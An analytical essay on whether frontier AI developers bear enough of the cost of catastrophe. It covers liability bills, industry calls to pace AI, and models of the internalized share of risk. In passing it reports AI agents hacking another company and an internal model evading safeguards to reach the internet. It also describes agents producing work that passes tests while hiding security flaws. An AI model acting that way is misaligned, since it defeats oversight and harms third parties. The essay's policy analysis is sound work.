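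As evidence that such beliefs have influence, Hendrycks points to the ties between Anthropic's leaders and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. He also cites Andrew Critch, a Berkeley researcher who estimates that about 10 percent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior, and another 5 percent because they expect AI to be fitter for survival. These are one researcher's guesses, and they don't show whether such people make decisions at frontier developers. Hendrycks concedes that perhaps none of the people he names would endorse human extinction, but argues that they might accept a higher risk of it for the sake of an enormous amount of future well-being.

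A leader who thinks that a world of happy AIs would make up for 90 percent of what humanity lost by dying out could accept a much larger risk. In the example in which people should accept a risk of up to 20 percent, this leader would count extinction as a loss of 0.4 units instead of 4, and would accept a risk of up to 71 percent. Such a leader might care deeply about others and still be more dangerous than a selfish one, because the selfish leader would at least be afraid to die.

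But a utilitarian has no reason to expect that the AI that kills everyone will be happy. An AI that escapes human control might pursue goals unrelated to anybody's well-being, and it might not be sentient. Utilitarians who want a future full of flourishing AIs therefore still need to solve the alignment problem first. If the leader thought there was only a 10 percent chance of happy successors, the acceptable risk would rise from 20 percent to just under 22.

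Utilitarians also have an unusually strong reason to wait. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than 10 million years in colonizing space in return for a one-percentage-point cut in existential risk, because a good future could last so long. This view is far more cautious than that of Jones's selfish founder. It is also hard to reconcile with racing competitors over a matter of months, unless the utilitarian believes that somebody worse would win.

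Hendrycks's argument is strongest for choices that utilitarians might face later, such as whether to hand control of society to AIs they believe have better values than voters do. In the decisions developers are making now, the danger is more likely to come from altruists who want humanity to survive and are confident that they are the safest people to build the technology.

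## Whether developers act as if they bore the risk

AI companies' actions may be better evidence than interviews of how much their leaders' stated fears restrain them. In a 2025 comment, Barnett argued that if these companies wanted to go slower and raced only because their rivals did, they would lobby internationally for measures to slow everyone down, while building as fast as they could in the meantime. He knew of no such lobbying and concluded that they might not want a much slower pace.

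Whether a company asks for a limit on how fast all developers can move is a reasonable test of whether it likes the current speed or fears falling behind. A company that fears falling behind has a reason to ask, because a limit on everyone reduces the danger without making the company lose its place, while one that likes the current speed has no reason to.

### Calls for everyone to slow down

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In the July letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), developers' employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow,"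 which is very close to Shulman's account of the race. But they asked only for the means to slow down and left open when anyone should use them.

According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list on July 28, when it had 1,134 names (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Of these, 533 were from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, which leaves at most 18 from all other companies combined, including xAI.

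Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. In a more cautious statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future."

By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models. He proposed that every frontier developer let outside evaluators work inside the company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk, Altman and Hassabis all publicly agreed with the essay's direction within nine hours. Musk, whose xAI is now part of SpaceX, had signed a 2023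 open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful models, but had not joined the industry-wide calls for a slowdown that came before Amodei's essay.

Meta's position is less clear. Some of its staff signed the July letter, but Berkowitz's account of that day in September includes no endorsement from Meta. In May, a newsletter, AI Weekly's *Musk, Zuckerberg killed Trump's AI safety order in three phone calls* (2026), claimed that Musk and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had helped stop a draft executive order on AI safety. If that is true, Musk worked against a safety measure in private four months before he endorsed Amodei's essay in public. He may have changed his mind over the summer, as several others did, but the claim is a reason to look at private lobbying as well as posts on X.

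On November 30, Amodei and OpenAI both published proposals for rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It also calls for speed limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace at the frontier in general. Government agencies or organizations they license would do the testing. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the government would block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

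In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limiting how smart AI becomes relative to people and requiring developers to prove their safeguards are adequate before passing each new threshold. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." He has a point, since OpenAI calls the limits "evolving," and a company could support an evolving limit without expecting it ever to restrict its work.

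Any real limit needs a way to measure what it limits. Downes notes that OpenAI's essay points to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a standard for tracking progress. Counting only the computing operations used in training would be simpler, but it would miss gains from better algorithms.

### What developers did without being told to

OpenAI stopped training models in July after its agents hacked Hugging Face. Altman called the hack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally." In September, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

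Anthropic postponed pre-training its next model from November until at least January. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the delay. More than 100 technical staff moved to safety and security work while smaller research projects continued, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), which cites TechCrunch.

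The cost of the delay is hard to estimate. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, average about $45 billion a year over two decades, or around $5 billion for six weeks. The company can still use those computers to serve customers and run smaller experiments, which would make the cost much lower, but the cost could be much higher if a rival released a better model in the meantime and customers switched. Training runs are also delayed for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips, so a company could present a delay it needed anyway as a safety measure.

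After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it in research to make later models more capable. Researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks. If the new one would have made their work 20 percent faster, they lose two or three days of progress by waiting. Amodei presents the wait as a small first step.

### What developers asked for on liability

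OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois in the spring of 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would create a shield against liability for mass harm, and said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still getting the technology to people and businesses (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* protects a developer from liability for "critical harm," which means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that acts without meaningful human intervention and does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The developer is protected only if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol,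 followed that protocol until the model's release, and published a report on the model's risks.

Under these rules, a developer's liability could vanish once a disaster became large enough. If an AI acting on its own did $900 million of damage, the victims could sue for all of it, but if it did $1 billion, a developer that met the conditions would owe nothing. Without the shield, a $1 trillion company that was fully liable for a $5 trillion attack its AI carried out alone could pay only 20 percent of the damages. The shield would reduce that to zero. An attack by criminals using the model might fall outside the shield, because people directed it. Even with the shield, shareholders could lose everything if customers left.

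Weil told Fortune that the bill's approach was "pretty indefensible" because developers would get nearly total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, noted that courts dealing with highly dangerous activities don't usually ask whether the harm was intentional or reckless. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card."

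The bill Anthropic supported instead, SB 3261, would require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It would make them liable for certain harms to children but, as Munis describes it, would add no new liability for catastrophes. The reports could give victims evidence for a lawsuit. Still, Anthropic was defending existing liability, and liability is not among the five elements Amodei wants in AI legislation.

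Google, xAI and Meta could have benefited from SB 3444 without lobbying for it, since it would probably have covered them too, according to a Wired report quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). In the same report, the policy director of the Secure AI project said that 90 percent of the Illinois residents it had polled opposed exempting AI companies from liability. By May, Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* was suggesting that OpenAI might have "seen which way the wind is blowing." The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* shows that the state senate sent the bill back to a committee on May 22. In July, the governor signed a different bill, SB 315, which requires frontier developers to publish how they comply with safety standards, according to JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* (2026).

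OpenAI's support for the shield suggests that it takes lawsuits seriously, because a company has little reason to seek protection from a cost it never expects to pay. That helps Weil's case that liability can influence developers. It is much less relevant to Barnett's argument that developers would die along with everyone else, because a chief executive who is terrified of extinction could still prefer not to pay for disasters that everyone at the company survives.

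### Rival explanations

Developers may have called for slower AI because they fear a catastrophe, but each act has other possible explanations.

| Act | Fear of catastrophe | Fear of lawsuits or new laws | Advantage over rivals | Share sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stops or delays training (July, September) | Its models had evaded its controls | Its agents had hacked other companies | Unlikely, since it lost time | It was still considering a sale in 2026 |
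| Leaders endorse pacing (September) | The Hugging Face attack alarmed them | Congress was under pressure to act before an election | Depends on the kind of limit | Anthropic was preparing to sell shares |
| Anthropic delays training (November) | Amodei's stated reason | Support for new restrictions was growing | A careful image attracts staff and customers | The sale was already over |
| OpenAI backs SB 3444 (spring) | Poor fit | Would remove some of the largest claims | Would protect big rivals too | Would leave investors less to worry about |
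| Anthropic opposes SB 3444 (spring) | Keeps a reason for developers to be careful | Poor fit, since it gave up protection | Sets it apart from OpenAI | Makes it look responsible |

In September, Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." Regulatory capture is when an industry gets the government to write rules that serve its own interests. Anthropic's delay, eleven weeks later, partly meets his challenge. But Amodei had a fair reason not to rely on voluntary action alone. He said that some useful kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support. An agreement between rivals to hold back products can be illegal under competition law, even if its purpose is safety.

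In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei called for slower development while his company, Anthropic, was winning the race and preparing to go public. Whether a leading company gains from a limit depends on how the limit works. Suppose Anthropic scores 100 on a capability scale, a rival scores 90, and both improve by 10 points a year, so the rival is a year behind. A speed limit of 5 points a year would put the rival two years behind. A ceiling of 110 would stop Anthropic after a year and let the rival catch up a year later. Amodei proposes both speed limits and thresholds that would block dangerous models. His proposal could therefore help or hurt Anthropic, depending on which of these Congress adopted and how strictly.

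If Karpf is right that Anthropic was ahead, protecting a lead can't explain why Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed. They may have hoped that Anthropic would slow down first. All four companies might also gain from rules that smaller companies can't afford to follow. According to the blogger Simon Willison, Amodei has called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the output of someone else's model. That would protect Anthropic from imitators as well as make dangerous abilities harder to copy. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download.

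Fear of regulation is harder to rule out. Berkowitz thinks publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms, such as the forced pause Senator Sanders is pushing for. Anthropic had its own reason to worry, since the administration's October 9 warning to developers followed the disclosure of a breach by the company, as Eastland reports. But Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas. A company that mainly feared regulation would more likely ask Congress to override the states.

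The share sale explains the September essay better than it explains the November delay. Anthropic announced the delay eleven days after completing the sale, when good publicity could no longer raise the price investors had paid, though it may have waited until it had the money. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI may have given up very little by waiting, because private investors were still eager to fund it.

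### Evidence that would tell them apart

The best evidence that a company is concerned about catastrophe would be restraint that it keeps up even though it costs a lot of money and rivals don't match it. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission. But he also says that many people join because of the company's responsible practices, and that when new hires tell the companies they turned down why, as he asks them to, those companies become much more interested in the practices. If he's right, better recruits make up for what some restraint costs, and a purely commercial company might copy it.

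Events over the next few months will help explain the November delay. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether anyone else will slow down. If rivals keep training and take customers from Anthropic, and it still extends the delay because its safety work isn't finished, publicity would be a poor explanation. If Anthropic ends the delay promptly in January after a rival pulls ahead, the delay would look more like something it was willing to do only while it was ahead.

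Restraint that a company doesn't publicize would be even more convincing, because publicity could hardly be the motive. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who have access similar to an employee's. Such evaluators could later report that a company had held back a model without announcing it. They might also find that a company had announced a delay but continued nearly the same work under another name.

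Lobbying would be stronger evidence if a company asked for something that would hurt it more than its rivals. For example, a developer in the lead could back a strict capability ceiling, or a rich one could support uncapped strict liability. It would also help to compare what companies tell legislators in private with what their leaders write in public, and to check whether they still ask for limits once political pressure fades.

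### Barnett's prediction and the internalized share

Leaders of four of the five largest American developers have endorsed a slower pace, and Anthropic and OpenAI have proposed rules to bring it about. Barnett's observation that companies weren't lobbying for slower AI is therefore no longer true. By his own reasoning, this change is evidence that the companies would prefer a collective limit and feel unable to slow down enough alone, which favors Shulman's view on this point.

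The change of position still fits part of Barnett's argument, that developers' speed reflects what they believe about the risk. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time. He says faster progress and the Hugging Face attack changed his mind. If competition alone had kept Anthropic from slowing down, he would presumably have wanted a limit all along.

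Competition does seem to have affected what Amodei did next. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Shulman predicted in 2025 that most leaders who took AGI seriously would want about that long if they had no rivals. Anthropic, acting alone, delayed for at least six weeks, or about 6 to 12 percent of the time Amodei would like the whole industry to have. The gap is only a crude measure of the effect of competition, because Anthropic may delay again and because time spent on safety is worth more when every developer spends it than when only one does. Amodei also worries about China, and says democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead.

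None of this shows how large the internalized share is. A self-interested company should delay if

> its own loss from a catastrophe × the cut in risk it expects > the cost of the delay

If a six-week delay costs $5 billion, a company with $1.75 trillion to lose should accept it if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points, while a company with a tenth as much to lose should accept it only for a cut of at least 3 points. An outsider who sees a company delay can't tell whether it has a lot to lose or strongly believes that the delay will help.

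As in Shavell's model, the loss to everyone else doesn't affect the decision. A 0.3-point cut in the chance of a $5 trillion attack would justify the same delay as an equal cut in the chance of extinction, even though the company would bear a far smaller share of the cost of extinction. Leaders who acted purely out of concern for strangers might also choose a six-week delay.

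## How large the uncounted cost is

Nobody knows how likely an AI catastrophe is, so any overall figure for the internalized share depends on assumed probabilities. Made-up numbers can still show which assumptions affect the answer most. Suppose a company is worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading, and each year has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of harm, a 0.1 percent chance of causing the $5 trillion cyberattack and a 0.01 percent chance of causing human extinction. Suppose also that a life is worth $10 million, that courts always hold the company liable and that it has no insurance.

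### An estimate for one company

The table shows the expected losses per year.

| Disaster | Yearly chance (illustrative) | Total cost | Owners' loss | Everyone's expected loss | Owners' expected loss | Owners' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm within assets | 1% | $100 billion | $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| Cyberattack on several countries | 0.1% | $5 trillion | $1.75 trillion | $5 billion | $1.75 billion | 35% |
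| Extinction | 0.01% | $82 quadrillion | $1.75 trillion | $8.2 trillion | $0.175 billion | 0.002% |
| **All three** | | | | **$8.2 trillion** | **$2.9 billion** | **0.04%** |
| **Without extinction** | | | | **$6 billion** | **$2.75 billion** | **46%** |

The owners bear about 0.04 percent of the $8.2 trillion expected cost, so nearly all of it is uncounted. The total is about 7 percent of what the world produces in a year. Without extinction, the uncounted cost is only $3.25 billion a year, which a company this size could pay.

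Extinction makes up more than 99.9 percent of the world's expected loss but only 6 percent of the owners'. Halving the chance of extinction would be worth $4.1 trillion a year to the world and $87.5 million to the owners. Halving the chance of the $100 billion accident would be worth $500 million to each. Owners who cared only about their money would therefore rather have the company prevent the accident than extinction.

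The estimate leaves out the owners' lives, which are too few to change the share.

### Changing one assumption at a time

| Assumption changed | Owners' expected loss | Everyone's expected loss | Owners' share | Share without extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.9 billion | $8.2 trillion | 0.04% | 46% |
| Extinction risk of 1% a year | $20.3 billion | $820 trillion | 0.002% | 46% |
| $1 million per life | $2.9 billion | $826 billion | 0.35% | 46% |
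| Modest weight on future people | $2.9 billion | $24.6 trillion | 0.01% | 46% |
| One trillion future people count fully | $2.9 billion | $1 quadrillion | 0.0003% | 46% |
| 50% chance that a court finds the company liable | $1.6 billion | $8.2 trillion | 0.02% | 23% |
| $20 billion of insurance, priced by risk | $2.9 billion | $8.2 trillion | 0.04% | 46% |
| $1 trillion of insurance, priced by risk | $3.9 billion | $8.2 trillion | 0.05% | 63% |
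| Rivals would create 90% of the extinction risk anyway | $2.8 billion | $826 billion | 0.34% | 46% |
| Customers leave for good after the $100 billion accident | $19.4 billion | $8.2 trillion | 0.24% | 321% |

The chance of extinction determines whether the overall share is closer to 46 percent or to 0.002 percent. Extinction accounts for most of everyone's expected loss unless its probability is below about 1 in 14 million a year.

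Published estimates are far higher than that. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite and lean toward the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10 percent existential risk from AI over the next century. Ord's figure includes disasters that some people survive but from which humanity never recovers. This is about 0.1 percent a year, or 0.01 percent for each of ten equally dangerous developers. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent within ten years is about ten times as high per year. Shulman and Thornley point out that the case for preventing catastrophes often requires only that the risk exceed some low value. The same is true of the conclusion that the owners' share is tiny.

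The weight given to future people can change the company's share even more. In his paper on safety spending, Jones considers a "modest" degree of altruism, with as many future people as there are people alive now and each future life worth twice the remaining life of an average American today. This triples the cost of extinction. Counting a trillion future people at $10 million each would make a one-in-a-million cut in extinction risk worth about $10 trillion, or nearly 9 percent of a year's world output. Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject policies that demanded such sacrifices, so they base their case for government action on people alive today. Counting only those people seems the right baseline here too, since the company's share is already tiny without future people.

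The value of a life has less effect within the range that economists usually consider. Jones varies it from $5 million, in case existing estimates are too high, to $15 million, which allows for benefits of AI such as longer lives. As the value rises across that range, the owners' share falls from 0.07 to 0.02 percent.

Unlike these valuations, the chance of being held liable changes the owners' expected loss. If that chance is 50 percent, the loss falls by almost half, assuming the company keeps its value whenever it wins in court. If the $5 trillion attack would ruin the company whatever the verdict, the owners' share of the cost, excluding extinction, is 38 percent instead of 23.

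Customers could cost the owners more than courts could. If customers left for good after the $100 billion accident, the owners would lose the whole $1.75 trillion, and the owners' expected loss would be more than three times everyone's expected loss from the two smaller disasters. Much of the owners' loss would be a gain for rivals. Nobody knows whether customers would leave. BP's customers didn't, and many businesses would find it hard to replace an AI model they had built their products around.

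Insurance makes little difference at the amounts companies can buy. A policy that pays up to $20 billion for either of the smaller disasters would have a fair premium of $220 million a year. It would save the owners an expected $200 million a year in damages from the $100 billion accident. The other $20 million would go to victims of the cyberattack, whom the company could not have paid in full, so the owners would gain nothing from that part of the premium. This is why Trout thinks the law has to require such cover. The premium also has to reflect the company's actual risk. If the insurer charged the same amount however careful the company was, the policy would reduce the company's financial incentive to be careful by $200 million a year. If insurers were willing to sell it, compulsory cover of $1 trillion would raise the company's share of the cost, excluding extinction, to 63 percent.

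When only added risk is counted, the owners' share of the expected loss can rise while deterrence weakens. If rivals would create 90 percent of the extinction risk anyway, everyone's expected loss from the company's decision falls by about 90 percent. The owners' own expected loss falls only slightly, so their share rises almost tenfold, but they have less reason to hold back because they have less to lose.

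### Benefits that go to other people

A company that bears 0.04 percent of the cost of a catastrophe would take 2,500 times too much risk if it received all the benefits of its technology. But customers and the public receive most of the benefits, and because the company ignores those, it takes less risk than that.

*Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus 2004) estimates how much of the value of new technology its creators keep. Nordhaus compared productivity growth with profit margins in American businesses outside farming between 1948 and 2001. Margins were only slightly wider when productivity was growing quickly, but they should have been much wider if innovators kept most of the gains from their inventions. He concluded that innovators capture about 7 percent of the benefit at first, and that imitation and competition reduce this share by roughly a fifth each year.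 Over the whole life of an innovation, they capture about 2.2 percent, with his estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3.3 percent.

His figure includes only profit above the normal return on an investment. It is a reasonable measure of the incentive to take on a new project, because investors could earn the normal return elsewhere.

Nordhaus's estimate that companies capture 2.2 percent of the benefits of their innovations may be too low for frontier AI. He notes that drug companies seem to keep a substantial fraction of the value of their products while their patents last, and only a handful of companies can afford to train frontier models. But he expected information to be especially hard to profit from because it is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. Technology shares gained nearly $6 trillion between 1995 and 2000, but he estimated that faster innovation justified a gain of about $410 billion.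 If a company's $1.75 trillion value came entirely from innovation profits, and it captured 2.2 percent of the benefits, its technology would have to be worth about $80 trillion to the world. Investors may believe that, or they may expect AI companies to keep much more than 2.2 percent.

### When the two errors cancel

Suppose that a company receives a fraction *g* of a project's benefits and bears a fraction *s* of its expected harm. Society should want the project if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. A company that cares only about its own gains and losses will go ahead if

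> expected harm < (*g* ÷ *s*) × expected benefit

This is the earlier ratio test with the company's shares put in, so the two errors cancel when *g* and *s* are equal. If *g* is 2.2 percent and *s* is 0.04 percent, the company accepts up to about $60 of expected harm for each $1 of benefit. Without extinction, *s* is 46 percent and the company accepts only 5 cents of expected harm for each $1 of benefit, so it is about 20 times too cautious.

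For a single disaster that costs more than the company is worth, *s* is $1.75 trillion divided by the total cost. This is 2.2 percent when the disaster costs about $80 trillion. At $10 million per life, that is 8 million deaths, slightly more than the roughly 7 million Jones gives for COVID-19 worldwide. The company would be too cautious about launching a new technology that risked a smaller disaster than this, and too reckless if it risked a larger one.

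This result is surprisingly favorable to the companies, and it depends on generous assumptions. If courts held the company liable only half the time, and it otherwise kept its value, the errors would cancel at $40 trillion. If it captured 10 percent of the benefits and was always liable, the errors would cancel at $17.5 trillion. A leader who also wanted power or fame would accept more risk than either figure implies.

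The result also applies only to decisions about whether to introduce a technology at all. A company that skips a precaution to save money keeps the entire saving, so *g* is 100 percent. In a race, *g* can be higher. Suppose releasing a model two months early earns a company $10 billion, but $9 billion of this comes from rivals' profits. Customers gain $2 billion by getting the model sooner. The world gains $3 billion in total, so the company's private gain is 333 percent of the total benefit.

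The table shows how much expected harm the company would accept for each $1 of benefit to the world. The right amount is $1.

| Decision | Company's share of the benefit | $100 billion accident | $5 trillion attack | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a new technology | 2.2% | $0.02 | $0.06 | $1,000 |
| Skip a precaution to save money | 100% | $1 | $2.86 | $47,000 |
| Release a model before a rival | 333% | $3.33 | $9.52 | $156,000 |

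Companies don't capture all the benefits of new technologies, which is a good reason not to expect too many of them, but this gives little reason to expect enough safety work. Most of the current dispute about frontier developers is about their speed and precautions. A company in a race can take too much risk even when it could pay for an accident in full. When the accident would be extinction, the company takes far too much risk in all three cases.

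Safety work can benefit others in ways the developer isn't paid for, even when the possible harm is small. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies a chatbot to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies. If the chatbot gives customers bad legal advice, the agencies lose money or reputation. Extra safety training by the developer helps all of them, but the developer recovers only part of the benefit when it negotiates its fees, so it may spend too little on safety. The agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because a safer chatbot also helps each of them take business from the others. Tsoy excludes catastrophes, so the model shows only that a developer can underspend on safety when its mistakes mainly hurt its own customers.

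### How published models treat the gap

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy whose industries can switch to a new technology that becomes more productive at a faster rate than the old one but may turn out to be harmful. Each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe, so the best plan is to introduce it gradually, starting in the industries where it could do the least damage.

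In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is harmful. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, and half of the industries using the technology can't switch back. The damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Companies pay the square root of that multiple, so a company that causes damage worth four times its output pays twice its output, or 50 percent of the damage. At the worst level of damage, companies pay 45 percent, almost the same share as in the estimate above without extinction.

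If the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, their formulas imply that industries should all finish switching after about 43 years, whereas companies would finish after about 30. If the new technology improves by 3.8 percent a year, they should finish after about 59 years, because a more powerful technology can do more damage, but companies would finish after about 40.

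Acemoglu and Lensman's result depends on their assumption that companies keep all the value they produce as profit. If companies kept only 2.2 percent of the value but paid for 45 percent or more of the damage, they would switch too late. A company that kept all the profit and paid for only 0.04 percent of the damage would switch almost at once. It would also keep using the technology after the disaster, because its profits would exceed the damages it paid. Acemoglu and Lensman rule out this continued use by assuming that companies always want to stop once they can see the harm.

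They calculate that a tax could correct the companies' choices if it equaled the expected damage minus the part the company already counts. For the company in the estimate above, that would be $3.25 billion a year without extinction and $8.2 trillion with it. The larger tax is more than four times the company's value and more than it could pay, so it would amount to a ban. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until it has proved reasonably safe, which would require the government to know where the danger is.

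Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, focus on whether companies pay people to check the work of AI agents. Unchecked agents can produce work that looks good but does hidden damage, such as software that passes every test and contains a serious security flaw. In the model, the amount of harmful work is

> (1 − alignment) × (1 − share checked) × number of agents

Alignment measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the agents follow human intentions. If a company runs 1,000 agents with an alignment of 0.9 and has people check 60 percent of their work, the harmful work equals the output of 40 agents. The company pays a price for each unit of this harm, which the economists call the "priced liability wedge." It spends more on checking until the last dollar reduces what it pays for harm by only a dollar.

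If the company pays a fixed fraction of the harm, that fraction is its internalized share. Suppose that unchecked agents would do $100 million of damage, and that checking all their work costs $50 million but checking half costs only a quarter as much, because the company checks the easiest work first. Checking everything would be best for society, but a company that bears 46 percent of the harm would check only 46 percent of the work, and one that bears 0.04 percent would check almost none. Catalini and colleagues likewise find that spending on checks falls to the lowest feasible level as the price of harm approaches zero.

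A company bears a roughly fixed fraction of the cost of ordinary accidents, but in a catastrophe that fraction falls once the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. At $10 million per life, the owners of a $1.75 trillion company would bear 17.5 percent of that cost, but only 1.75 percent of the cost of ten million deaths.
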